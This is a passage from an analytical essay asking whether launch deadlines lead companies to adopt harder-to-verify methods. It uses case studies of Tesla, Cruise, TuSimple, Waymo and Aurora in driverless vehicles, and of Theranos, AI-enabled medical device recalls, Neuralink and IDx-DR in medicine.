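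Evidence from the software company gives some support to the third premise, that verification takes time and produces little that can be shown by the deadline. The company's target included completed changes but not reviewers' comments.

These studies measure haste, and often cuts in testing. None of them tests the fourth premise, that teams choose methods they can't verify because those methods perform by the deadline. The drug regulators were judging products designed by others. Hill and Stein included only structures solved by X-ray crystallography, so a laboratory that had switched to a quicker technique would have dropped out of their data.

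The software company comes closest to method substitution. It changed how it wrote and checked code, and researchers have only begun to measure how reliable automated reviewers are. But engineers can still read and test AI-written code if they have time. The order also specified AI as the way to meet the target, so the developers did not choose it after finding that a more checkable method would take too long.

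The lack of clear method substitution in these studies is therefore not evidence that it is rare. Researchers have to look for it in fields where engineers choose between techniques, some of which are much harder to check than others.

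## Driverless vehicles: launch dates and the choice of method

Companies that build driverless vehicles publicly announce launch dates, and their engineers can choose between designs they can test in parts and designs they mostly have to test as a whole. If deadlines push teams towards methods they can't verify, there should be examples in this industry, and Tesla is the most likely one. Since 2021 it has removed a sensor and replaced hand-written driving rules with a neural network, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has repeatedly set public dates for driverless cars.

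### Tesla removes its radar

Until 2021, Tesla's cars used eight cameras and a forward-facing radar to monitor the road. In May of that year, the company announced that new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would have no radar, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Phases Out Radar Sensors, Shifts to Camera-Based Autopilot* (2021).

A second sensor that fails independently of the first can greatly reduce the testing a car needs, but Tesla's radar may not have been good enough to do this. Musk argued that the cameras had become much more precise and that the radar now mostly added noise. But according to Carscoops, he also said that a very high-resolution radar, if one existed, would be better than cameras alone. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, thought that even the old radar had been a useful check on the cameras' mistakes.

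Some Tesla engineers feared that raindrops or bright sunlight would blind the cameras, and asked a former executive how to talk Musk out of removing radar. Musk overruled them, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*. People inside Tesla had therefore argued for keeping radar, which was probably the easier method to verify.

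CarExpert reported that, according to the Post's sources, Musk had singled out the radar as a part Tesla could remove to save money. Musk was also predicting full autonomy by the end of 2021, but these accounts don't connect that prediction with the radar.

The change also made the cars worse at first. Tesla limited its automatic steering to 75 mph and warned that two other features might not work at delivery, according to HotHardware's *Tesla Model 3, Model Y Ditch Radar To Adopt Camera-Based 'Tesla Vision'*. Krisher (2021) reported that Consumer Reports withdrew its top recommendation and that NHTSA stopped listing the cars as having automatic emergency braking and three other safety features. A team trying to impress someone by a deadline would be unlikely to choose a method that performs worse at the deadline.

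Tesla left some of the checking until after the sale. In a statement quoted in GearBrain's *Why Tesla is now shipping cars without radar sensors for Autopilot*, it said it removed radar from its best-selling models first because they would quickly give it a lot of driving data. This isn't verification, though it may be an efficient way to learn. The Post's sources described more crashes and near misses after the change. NHTSA is investigating several Tesla crashes in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian, according to ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026). The agency has not said whether radar would have prevented them.

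### The learned planner and Musk's test ride

Tesla's change of planner is a better candidate for method substitution. In the older software, neural networks recognised lanes, signs and other road users, and code written by engineers set the car's path. Version 12 of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system despite its name, replaced more than 300,000 lines of that code with a network trained on video of people driving, according to Tesla's release notes.

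A February 2022 recall shows what Tesla gave up by replacing hand-written rules with a neural network. NHTSA had objected to a feature that let cars roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Engineers had written the feature as an explicit rule, so they could switch it off in an update and check that it was off. A network that imitates people will tend to roll through stop signs because most people do. Engineers have to train it on examples of full stops, then test whether it stops fully everywhere.

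Walter Isaacson, who followed Musk for two years for the biography *Elon Musk* (2023), describes how the company made the choice. In December 2022 an engineer, Dhaval Shroff, told Musk about a project to build a planner that learned from human drivers. Shroff compared it to ChatGPT. Musk at first wondered whether a neural network was needlessly complicated. Shroff then showed him a car guided by the network driving around bins, fallen traffic cones and other debris, crossing lane lines where it had to.

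In mid-April 2023, Musk rode around Palo Alto with the head of Autopilot software beside him and three team members in the back. The car drove for 25 minutes among cyclists and pedestrians. Musk never touched the steering wheel, but he pressed the accelerator a couple of times when he thought the car was driving too cautiously. At the team's weekly meeting afterwards, he told the engineers, many of whom had doubted the project, to move resources to it.

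A 25-minute ride in a town covers roughly ten miles. Fortune (2025) reported that volunteers who log their drives later recorded about 21 miles between critical interventions in the city for one release of the learned planner and about 40 for its successor. If interventions come at random, a car that needs one every 21 miles on average has a 62 percent chance of finishing a ten-mile ride without an intervention. At one every 40 miles, the chance is 78 percent. The ride was therefore reasonable evidence that the new planner could drive at all, but it provided almost no evidence about how safe the planner was.

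In August 2023 Musk broadcast a longer demo, using a version of the new software, that went less well (Kothari 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*). About 20 minutes in, the car began to pull away at a red light and Musk had to brake. Tesla kept the planner and released it to customers for city driving in early 2024. According to Fortune, the company moved motorway driving to an end-to-end network at the end of September 2024.

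Isaacson's account meets two parts of the standard for evidence of method substitution. It records the decision at the time Musk made it, and the rejected alternative was Tesla's existing planner, parts of which engineers could inspect and test separately. But according to Isaacson, Musk chose the network because it drove well in front of him, not because of a date. This supports the second premise, that visible performance determines decisions.

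Dates may still have mattered in the background. Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road by 2020 (Mathews 2025, *Questions swirl as Tesla nears Austin launch day*). After Tesla had missed several promised dates, any method that seemed to be catching up would have looked attractive. But the missed dates were also evidence that the old method wasn't working, and a company with no deadlines might have replaced it for that reason.

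Tesla certainly wasn't short of cash, with about $22 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2022.

### Did the learned planner drive better?

The engineering argument for changing from written rules to a neural network is strong, since nobody can write a rule for every arrangement of bins and cones. Isaacson writes that Tesla's team found the network worked poorly until it had been trained on about a million video clips. Tesla could collect clips from its customers' cars, which gave it an unusual advantage with this method regardless of the launch date.

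The public performance figures are of limited use. The improvement from 21 to 40 miles is not evidence that learning beat the hand-written code, because both releases compared used a learned planner in the city. The drivers who report such figures also choose where to drive and decide what counts as critical.

According to Isaacson, Musk made the distance between human interventions the team's main measure and had the latest figure shown at the start of each meeting. This is a sensible measure of progress when a car needs help every few dozen miles, but it is much less sensitive to the failures that kill people. If a new release halves the number of ordinary interventions but doubles the rate of a fault that occurs once in a million miles, the distance between interventions will still nearly double.

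Reuters interviewed nine former workers who had labelled Tesla's driving footage, and seven said they would not trust the system to drive them (Weisberger, 2026, *Tesla FSD is so good its trainers won't ride in it*). But their job was to review mistakes, so they would have seen many even if the system rarely made them.

### The robotaxi launch in Austin

Tesla faced its clearest deadline in 2025, when Musk promised a commercial robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June. Investors cared about the date. Tesla's car revenue in the first quarter had fallen 20 percent from a year earlier, and one analyst had feared that the company would "gingerly walk away from its June commitments", Fortune reported. Another analyst told clients that most of the potential rise in Tesla's value depended on autonomy, beginning with the June launch.

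Tesla was late in preparing for its robotaxi launch in Austin. It had begun testing there with safety drivers only a few weeks before Mathews's article of 26 May. The city's fire and transport departments were still waiting for guides on how emergency crews should handle the cars. Competitors usually provide these guides well before a launch. NHTSA had asked Tesla whether the system was acceptably safe and had given it until mid-June to reply. Electrek's *Tesla has yet to start testing its robotaxi service without driver* reported that Tesla had not yet tested the service in Austin without someone behind the wheel.

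Bloomberg had reported 12 June as the expected date of Tesla's robotaxi launch, but Musk then "tentatively" named 22 June and said the date could shift again because the company was being "super paranoid about safety", according to RetailWire's *Tesla Delays Highly Anticipated Robotaxi Reveal* (2025).

The service opened on 22 June but was much smaller than the one he had described over the years. About a dozen Model Y cars carried passengers with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025). A fire department official told Mathews that Tesla had already added four safeguards to its plan but would not say what they were.

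Tesla therefore met its date mainly by promising less. It had chosen the learned planner two years earlier, so the launch can't have caused that choice. The deadline may have shortened testing, since passengers were riding in the cars within weeks of the first local tests. But putting an observer in each car also made it safer to gather evidence, provided the observer was attentive and could stop the car in time.

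A former manager disputes that Tesla supervised its test operators properly. Javier Medrano, who ran testing in Houston from October 2024 until May 2025, says in a lawsuit that Tesla fired him for reporting safety problems. He also accuses the company of overextending the operators who oversaw the cars, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*. Medrano says he was responsible for 38 operators, although his department's guideline was 15 per manager, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *被解雇的特斯拉FSD区域经理起诉前东家* (2026). No court has tested these claims. A launch date might have worsened the staff shortage they describe, but the shortage could equally have come from saving money.

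### Tesla's record since the launch

By the end of January 2026, Tesla's Austin service had reported 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000. Electrek calculated that this was nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers, according to Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the 95 percent range for 14 crashes runs from about one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000, and Tesla's figure for human drivers is about one every 230,000. Different definitions of a crash might explain part of it. The latest five crashes included a car reversing into a pole or tree at 1 mph and a collision between a bus and a stationary Tesla. Human drivers often don't report such bumps, and the bus driver may have been at fault.

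Tesla removed its observers gradually. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet seemed to be running without them by August 2026, 14 months after the launch. Remote staff can still affect what a car does. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that in July, one of four newly filed crash reports described a collision involving a remote operator.

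On 3 September, Tesla began offering rides in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the company's robotaxis had by then driven just over a million miles without a monitor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July. Even with no deaths in those miles, the rule of three would only put the death rate below 300 per 100 million miles, about 275 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Tesla must have based its decision to launch on other evidence, such as simulation, supervised driving or its engineers' judgement.

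The next day, NHTSA began auditing the data Tesla used to self-certify that the Cybercab meets federal rules, which normally require controls and mirrors that the car lacks. The agency already had other investigations open, including ones into Teslas that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road under partial automation and into late crash reports, according to ABC News. In October it also began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026). The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles, and NHTSA has not decided whether to open a full investigation.

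Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). That number means little without knowing how many miles they drove and how severe each crash was.

Tesla announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but did not say whether this included supervised driving, Kothari reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. If Tesla published the details, ten million unsupervised miles would be enough for a useful comparison of injury rates with human drivers, but far too few to compare death rates. The fleet had grown to more than 1,300 vehicles, according to one crowdsourced count, mostly in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions. Kothari reported in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that the cars still have drivers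 in the San Francisco Bay Area, where California's rules are stricter.

Musk also has a large personal incentive to expand. The pay package that shareholders approved in November 2025, worth up to $1 trillion, includes a target of one million robotaxis in operation.

### Cruise and TuSimple

General Motors, which owned Cruise, had told investors it would launch a robotaxi service in 2019. In July of that year Cruise's chief executive, Dan Ammann, publicly postponed the launch for more testing and gave no new date. Under his successor, Kyle Vogt, Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. It set a target of $1 billion in revenue for 2025 and expanded to several other cities.

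On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. The car had therefore tried to move out of traffic instead of staying where it was. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct the "Collision Detection Subsystem" listed in its recall notice. The crash is poor evidence that an opaque method is dangerous, because engineers could find the fault in a named part of the software and change it within weeks.

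The official findings are mostly about Cruise's lack of candour. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise also hired, found that the company had failed to tell regulators plainly about the dragging, and blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports and, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, admitted submitting a false report. Current and former employees told the New York Times that Vogt had put speed ahead of safety, but neither Exponent nor Quinn Emanuel attributed the crash to a launch date or a revenue target.

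TuSimple, a driverless-truck company that competed with Starsky, promised a run with nobody aboard by the end of 2021 and met that deadline on 22 December, when one of its trucks drove 80 miles between Tucson and Phoenix. In April 2022 another of its trucks, with a safety driver and an engineer in the cab, swerved across a motorway near Tucson and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt.

The Wall Street Journal obtained an internal TuSimple report on the crash. According to the report, someone had not restarted the driving system properly before switching it on, and the truck carried out a two-and-a-half-minute-old command to turn left. TuSimple attributed the crash to human error. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the newspaper that ordinary safeguards should have stopped the truck from acting on such an old command.

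More than a dozen former employees and outside analysts told the Journal that TuSimple was taking risks on public roads in its rush to market. Federal regulators opened an investigation but have not published a finding that the schedule was to blame. The missing safeguard was something engineers can check in an afternoon, so if the former employees are right, the rush led TuSimple to skip tests rather than to choose a method that nobody could test. TuSimple had also raised more than $1 billion by selling shares to the public a year earlier, so a lack of money probably doesn't explain the rush.

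### Waymo and Aurora change their promises

Waymo had said it would open a driverless service to the public in 2018. The service launched in the suburbs of Phoenix that December, with a few hundred existing test passengers and a trained driver behind the wheel of every car. The company said the drivers were there for passengers' comfort and convenience. It did not offer fully driverless rides to the general public until October 2020.

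Waymo was cautious despite its driving experience. According to Kothari, its cars had taken ten years to cover their first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads, and had reached that total by the launch. Both Waymo and Tesla opened their services on time with a person in the front seat. But when Tesla launched the Cybercab, a car in which nobody could take the wheel, its robotaxis had driven only about a million miles without a monitor.

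Aurora, which makes driving systems for trucks, postponed its launch instead. In 2021 it planned to start a commercial driverless service in late 2023, and it later moved the date to the end of 2024. In October 2024 it postponed the launch again, to April 2025, because it had not finished validating the system. Aurora had made a completed safety case a condition of launching, so the unfinished work was visible as a list of claims that still lacked enough evidence. At the end of April 2025, its trucks began driving between Dallas and Houston with no one at the wheel.

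About two weeks later, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat as an observer. Paccar, which made the trucks, had asked for this because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, wrote that the observer would not drive and that the company didn't think one was necessary for safety. Aurora's safety case had not satisfied Paccar, which had enough influence to get the observer added. Paccar's request concerned the truck, not the driving software, so it isn't evidence that Aurora had rushed its choice of method.

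Aurora had about $1.2 billion in cash and investments when it launched, and Waymo had the backing of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Both could afford a delay that would have closed Starsky. Their money allowed them to wait, but TuSimple and Cruise were also well funded.

### Well-funded companies also want end-to-end learning

Companies with long funding runways have also adopted end-to-end learning, which suggests that short runways are not the main reason for adopting it. In October 2024 Waymo published a research model called EMMA, a single network that plans a path from camera images. Its researchers said that the model needed a lot of computation and could not yet use lidar or radar, the sensors that measure distance directly. Waymo has since trained more of its commercial system end to end. It has also raised $16 billion in a single funding round, according to Tech Brew.

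Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, built its system around end-to-end learning from the beginning. It was a small start-up then, so the choice fits the idea that companies with little money prefer methods that show results early. But the choice also fits the founders' stated belief that learning would work better, and Wayve kept the method after raising more than $1 billion in 2024. Wayve's survival may also reflect investors' choices about which companies to fund.

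Companies differ more in the software they keep around the network. Waymo says that its system still produces separate descriptions of objects and the road, and that another part of the software checks each planned path before the car follows it. Aurora combines learned models with explicit rules, such as stopping at red lights, that engineers can test. Tesla has fewer independent checks, partly because it wants to sell millions of cars with the same cheap sensors. Lack of time may well affect how many of these checks a team builds. But Tesla had more money than most of its competitors and has worked on the problem for over a decade, so its choices are probably due more to cost and Musk's convictions.

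### How the cases bear on the fourth premise

The table uses the earlier standard. A case meets it if an alternative that was easier to verify was rejected and a date was one of the reasons.

| Decision | More checkable method rejected? | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla removes radar, 2021 | Probably | Cost, and Musk's view that cameras were better |
| Tesla adopts a learned planner, 2023 | Yes, in part | Better driving in a demo and on a test ride |
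| Tesla opens in Austin, 2025 | No, it kept its method | The June date, met with observers and few cars |
| Cruise expands, 2022–2023 | None reported | Growth targets, and haste according to employees |
| TuSimple's driverless run, 2021 | None reported | A promised date, and haste according to former employees |
| Waymo opens in Phoenix, 2018 | No, it kept its method | The promised year, met with safety drivers |
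| Aurora postpones, 2024 | No, it kept its method | Validation was unfinished |

None of these cases meets the full standard. Dates clearly influenced some companies' promises or schedules, and possibly their testing, but when a company clearly changed its method, the recorded reasons were cost and performance. This is only moderate evidence against the strong form of the claim, because seven decisions are a small sample and most of the evidence about motives comes from executives, journalists and unhappy former employees.

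Timing is another reason for doubt. Tesla took most of a year to get the learned planner from Musk's ride to customers' cars, and it needed a lot of data and computing power. A team with a demo in six weeks would find it easier to add another rule for the route. End-to-end learning may therefore be a poor choice under a very short deadline but attractive to a company with a year or two to show that it is catching up. Researchers who look only at the weeks before a launch would miss the effect of these longer deadlines.

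## Medical devices and diagnostics

A company that makes a medical device usually has to satisfy the FDA before launch, whereas driverless-car companies in much of the US decide for themselves how much evidence to gather. The evidence the FDA requires depends on the device's route to market. Under the 510(k) route, the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. It can often do this with laboratory tests and technical comparisons, without a trial on people. The De Novo route is for new devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. The company has to show that the device is reasonably safe and effective under certain conditions, and it can then serve as a predicate for others. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, such as artificial heart valves, and normally requires clinical trials.

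The FDA had long declined to enforce its device rules against tests that a laboratory develops and uses itself. Theranos relied on this exception when it launched.

### Theranos and the Walgreens launch

Theranos was close to running out of money in 2009. Ramesh Balwani, then the boyfriend of its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, guaranteed a line of credit and became the company's president, according to the SEC's (2018) complaint against him. In 2010 Theranos agreed to offer blood tests in Walgreens pharmacies using the miniLab, a new analyser still in development. Walgreens later worried about FDA approval, so in 2012 the companies agreed that its shops would at first send blood to Theranos's laboratories. They set the launch for September 2013.

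By then Theranos was short of cash again. The SEC put its cash and short-term securities in late 2013 at about $30 million. According to the Ninth Circuit appeals court's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), Balwani told Holmes in November that the company had $15 million in cash and was spending up to $2 million a week. At that rate, $30 million would last 15 weeks and $15 million less than eight. Walgreens had also made its next payment conditional on the launch, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), which gives the prosecution's account of the trial evidence.

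In July 2013, with the miniLab unfinished, Holmes and Balwani asked engineers to modify other manufacturers' analysers. These machines typically needed blood from a vein, but Theranos had promised tests on a few drops from a finger. Its scientists had two months to prepare as many finger-prick tests as they could. According to the prosecution, by the launch they had not validated a single test for patients on any version of Theranos's own device, and several had resigned over it. When they objected, Holmes replied that she had made a promise to Walgreens and didn't have "much of a choice but to go ahead with the launch".

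The SEC's complaint describes how Theranos processed the 200 or more tests on its menu.

| Equipment | Number of tests | Position on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| miniLab, the promised device | None | Unfinished |
| Theranos's older device, the Edison | 12 at most | Theranos had to validate each test itself |
| Commercial analysers modified for finger-prick blood | About 50 to 60 | Theranos had to validate each test itself |
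| Ordinary commercial equipment and outside laboratories | More than 100 | Established methods |

Theranos comes closer to the standard for method substitution than any of the driverless-car cases. The launch date was a stated reason for going ahead, although the evidence for this is later testimony. Theranos also had an alternative that was easier to check. It could have run all its tests on unmodified machines using blood drawn from a vein, as it already did for many of them.

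But vein draws counted against Theranos. Walgreens wanted to offer customers something new, so it tracked the percentage who needed a vein draw. Theranos kept promising less than 10 percent but never got below 40, and in August 2014 Walgreens cut its plans for the following year from 500 shops to 200. The method that was easiest to verify therefore also made Theranos look worst to its main customer, as the second premise would predict.

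The Theranos case fits the rest of the claim less well because engineers know how to verify a modified analyser. Volunteers can give blood from both a finger and a vein, and the laboratory can compare the results. If 300 pairs produced no serious disagreement on a particular test, the rule of three would put the rate of serious disagreement below 1 percent. Two months may have been too short to do this for 50 or 60 tests with enough sick people in each comparison. It was probably long enough for some of the tests, and Theranos could have opened with those and used vein draws for the rest.

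Theranos's demos also differed from the service it sold. Guests gave blood in a room with an Edison or a miniLab, which ran what employees called a "null protocol" while the laboratory tested some of the blood on other companies' machines. Walgreens executives saw such demos in July and August 2013, while engineers were modifying the other companies' machines. Letting viewers choose the conditions didn't make the demos much more reliable. When potential investors took a doctor's order to a Walgreens store, employees removed any tests that Theranos couldn't do with a finger prick, according to the SEC.

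### Separating the fraud from the change of method

Theranos could have changed its equipment without committing fraud by telling Walgreens that the miniLab was late and that it would use modified analysers in the meantime. It could also have lied about the miniLab without modifying any equipment. In separate trials, juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of defrauding investors. Balwani's jury also convicted him of defrauding patients, but Holmes's jury acquitted her of those charges. The Ninth Circuit upheld both sets of convictions in 2025.

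Theranos gained much more from substituting other companies' machines for its own because it lied about doing so. At the end of 2013, Walgreens agreed to pay part of a $100 million fee early. The SEC alleges that Walgreens wouldn't have agreed if it had known that other companies' machines ran most of the tests. An honest company would have had less to gain from modifying those machines. Theranos is therefore a poor guide to fields where the new method itself attracts investors. Tesla, for example, had no need to hide its neural network.

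A shortage of cash can't explain everything Theranos did. It raised more than $700 million between late 2013 and 2015, enough for more than six years of spending at $2 million a week. A careful management could have used that time to verify its tests or withdraw them. Theranos never used the miniLab on patients, and it kept using the Edison until mid-2015, although employees testified that the device consistently failed quality checks. Patients received false results, including a positive HIV test and a warning of a miscarriage in a healthy pregnancy. Federal inspectors concluded in late 2015 that the laboratory's deficiencies put patients' health in "immediate jeopardy".

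The experience of Theranos's staff is more relevant to honest teams than the decisions of its executives. Adam Rosendorff, who directed the laboratory from April 2013, repeatedly raised concerns about accuracy and resigned in November 2014, feeling "pressured to vouch for results" that he doubted. Staff at an honest company could face similar pressure if a payment depends on meeting a fixed launch date. Theranos became famous because its executives lied, so its case can't be used to estimate how often staff at honest companies face this pressure or how often their managers give in.

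### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Recalls provide evidence from companies that nobody has accused of fraud. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched FDA recall records up to November 2024 to 950 AI-enabled devices that the agency had authorized. Nearly all the devices had come through the 510(k) route. Companies had recalled 60 of them, some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement.

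About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. Many of the devices were too new to have had late recalls, but the study's survival estimates account for this. They imply that 3.4 percent of devices had a first recall in their first year, compared with about 1.6 percent a year in the next two years and 0.9 percent a year in the two after that. Some faults therefore seem to become apparent as soon as a device is used on ordinary patients, as we would expect if companies had tested too little beforehand.

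Lee and colleagues also checked the FDA's summaries for how each company had clinically validated its device. After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period, devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent range 1.6 to 4.7). Tinglong Dai, a co-author, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. That proportion is less informative than the odds, because the 510(k) route doesn't require such trials and many devices that weren't recalled will also have lacked them.

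Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices and also found more recalls among those with missing information on clinical studies. The two studies must cover many of the same devices, so the second isn't a fully independent check. Some companies may also have run studies that they did not report. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers in Lee and colleagues' study, but did not say which ones it doubted.

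The most relevant finding for the effect of investors concerns companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange.

| Type of company | Share of devices | Share of recalls | Share of recalled units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly traded | 53.2% | 91.8% | 98.7% |
| Private | 46.8% | 8.2% | 1.3% |

Devices from public companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (range 2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that this may reflect investor pressure for faster launches, but they did not measure launch speed and say it needs further study.

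Differences in unit sales could produce the same pattern. The study's totals imply that an average recall covered about 10,500 units at a public company and about 1,500 at a private one. If two equally good devices have a fault that appears in one unit in 10,000 each year, a company with 10,500 units in use has a 65 percent chance of seeing the fault within a year, and one with 1,500 has a 14 percent chance. The odds differ by a factor of about 11, which is more than the study found, even though neither company was careless. These unit numbers come from recalled products, and sales of other products may differ less. But the study did not adjust for sales, so it can't separate the effect of hurried launches from that of higher sales.

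Another possible explanation is that large companies have more staff who look for faults and report them. They may also sell families of similar products. The study counted a recall once for every device it affected, so a single fault in shared software could add a dozen recalls to the total. At least 27 of the recalls were for physical or biochemical hazards, which probably had little to do with the AI.

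The finding also fits poorly with the argument that a short runway leads to bad launches. Start-ups that depend on their next funding round are mostly private, so private companies should have had a larger share of recalls than of devices, but their share of recalls was far smaller. Their devices may be better, or they may have too few users for anyone to have noticed the faults.

One result in the study is consistent with investor pressure. Among recalled devices, 40 percent of those from private companies lacked clinical validation, compared with 78 percent at established public companies and 97 percent at smaller public ones. But private companies had only about 15 recalls, so a few products could have changed their figure a lot. Better evidence would come from recalls per unit in use, or from following the same companies before and after they went public. Even then, the result would concern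 only how much companies tested their devices. All 950 devices in the study use AI, and the study did not examine whether their makers had turned down a more checkable method.

### Neuralink's animal experiments

Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, is a more direct example of hurried testing. A Reuters investigation from December 2022, which RNZ also ran as *Musk's Neuralink faces federal probe, employee backlash over animal tests* (2022), drew on company documents and interviews with more than 20 current and former employees. By then Neuralink had missed several of Musk's deadlines for getting permission to test its implant in people. "We are simply not moving fast enough," he wrote to staff in February 2022. Some years earlier he had said he would trigger a "market failure" at the company unless it made more progress, which some employees took as a threat to close it. If they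 were right, Neuralink faced something like a funding deadline, which depended on how long Musk was willing to wait.

Reuters identified four experiments, on 86 pigs and two monkeys, in which human error weakened the results and staff had to repeat the work. In 2021, 25 of the 60 pigs in one study received implants of the wrong size. A scientist warned colleagues that this could be a "red flag" to the FDA, and the company repeated the experiment on 36 sheep. In two other operations, staff put the device on the wrong vertebra. Three current or former employees blamed a lack of preparation by staff working under great pressure.

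Five people who had worked on Neuralink's experiments said they had argued for testing one element at a time and drawing conclusions before going on. The company instead began new tests before fixing the problems in earlier ones. It cut back on testing rather than changing its method. The haste probably also wasted time, since a few more days of preparation would have been quicker than a second study on 36 animals.

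Musk and other executives did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment. The company had held a meeting that September to explain its procedures to worried employees. A few days before the report appeared, Musk said publicly, "We're extremely careful," and said that Neuralink used animals to confirm results, not to explore. But Reuters found many references to exploratory surgery in company records, and found that the head of animal care had ordered staff in October to remove the word "exploration" from study titles. In an earlier statement about experiments at the University of California, Davis, Neuralink had said its accusers opposed all use of animals in research, which can't be true of employees who ran its experiments.

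Official inquiries have mostly favored Neuralink. The US Department of Agriculture inspected both of its sites in January 2023 and found no breaches of animal-welfare rules beyond a 2019 incident that the company had reported itself (Taylor, 2023, *Regulator says found no animal welfare breaches at Musk firm beyond 2019*). In that incident, a surgeon used an unapproved sealant on a monkey's skull. The department's inspector general had opened a separate investigation. Sources told Levy, a Reuters reporter, that it was still going on in January 2025.

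FDA inspectors visited Neuralink in June 2023. At the California laboratory, they found no calibration records for a pH meter used in one study or for seven instruments used in another, and quality staff had not signed off on a final study report, BusinessLIVE (2024) reported. They found no problems in Texas. The FDA had approved human trials the month before, and it said Neuralink had provided enough information to support that decision. A former FDA official thought the agency should have inspected the company before approving the trials.

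These inquiries don't settle whether the employees were right. US rules don't limit how many animals a company may use, so a company can waste animals through haste without breaking the rules. Hurried work could explain the missing records, but so could ordinary sloppiness.

The FDA did at least keep the deadline from determining when people received the implant. In 2022 it rejected Neuralink's first request for a human trial, citing safety, and the first patient received an implant only in January 2024. In *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, Silverman reported Neuralink's November 2026 announcement that the FDA had approved the company's first pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. More than 30 people had taken part in its earlier studies.

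A competitor, Synchron, got permission for human trials in 2021, after tests on about 80 sheep. Both companies started in 2016, but Synchron was developing a different implant with less ambitious aims. When a regulator requires evidence before a device can be tested in people, a company in a hurry may therefore do better with the method that is easier to check.

### Testing an opaque system as a whole

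IDx-DR, an AI system for diabetic eye disease, is a good example of a regulator's demand for evidence working as intended. Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. The system determines from photographs whether a patient needs to see a specialist, without a doctor having to interpret the images. Its maker, IDx, had no comparable device to cite as a predicate, so it applied through the De Novo route, and the FDA authorised the system in April 2018.

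Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues described the trial that year in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System*. IDx froze the software beforehand and recruited 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care practices. Staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures, as they would in everyday use. Independent specialists then judged each patient from more detailed images.

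The analysis covered 819 patients, of whom 198 had more than mild disease. IDx-DR detected it in 173 of them, or 87 percent, and correctly ruled it out in 556 of the other 621, or 90 percent. The company had set targets of 85 and 82.5 percent in advance. With 198 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate is about 82 to 91 percent, which is narrow enough to put a useful limit on how often the system misses the disease.

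The trial established that limit without anyone having to trace how the neural networks reached their answers. (IDx-DR has separate detectors for different signs of disease, but the trial's conclusion doesn't depend on them.) An opaque method can therefore still be verifiable by a set date. The trial was manageable because the disease was common among the patients, specialists could establish the right answer soon afterwards, and the software didn't change during the trial.

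IDx's trial included too few people with rare eye conditions, such as tumours, to show how its system handles them, and the FDA authorised the system only for diabetic eye disease. It missed about one in eight cases of that disease.

IDx was a small private company founded in 2010, eight years before the authorisation. It had reason to pay for a trial because it couldn't sell the system without one. Anyone funding IDx knew that the company's future depended on the trial's result, whereas investors in Starsky could ignore that company's safety work. Other start-ups may have run out of money before completing similar trials, and we would be less likely to have heard of them.

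### Scarce money and familiar methods

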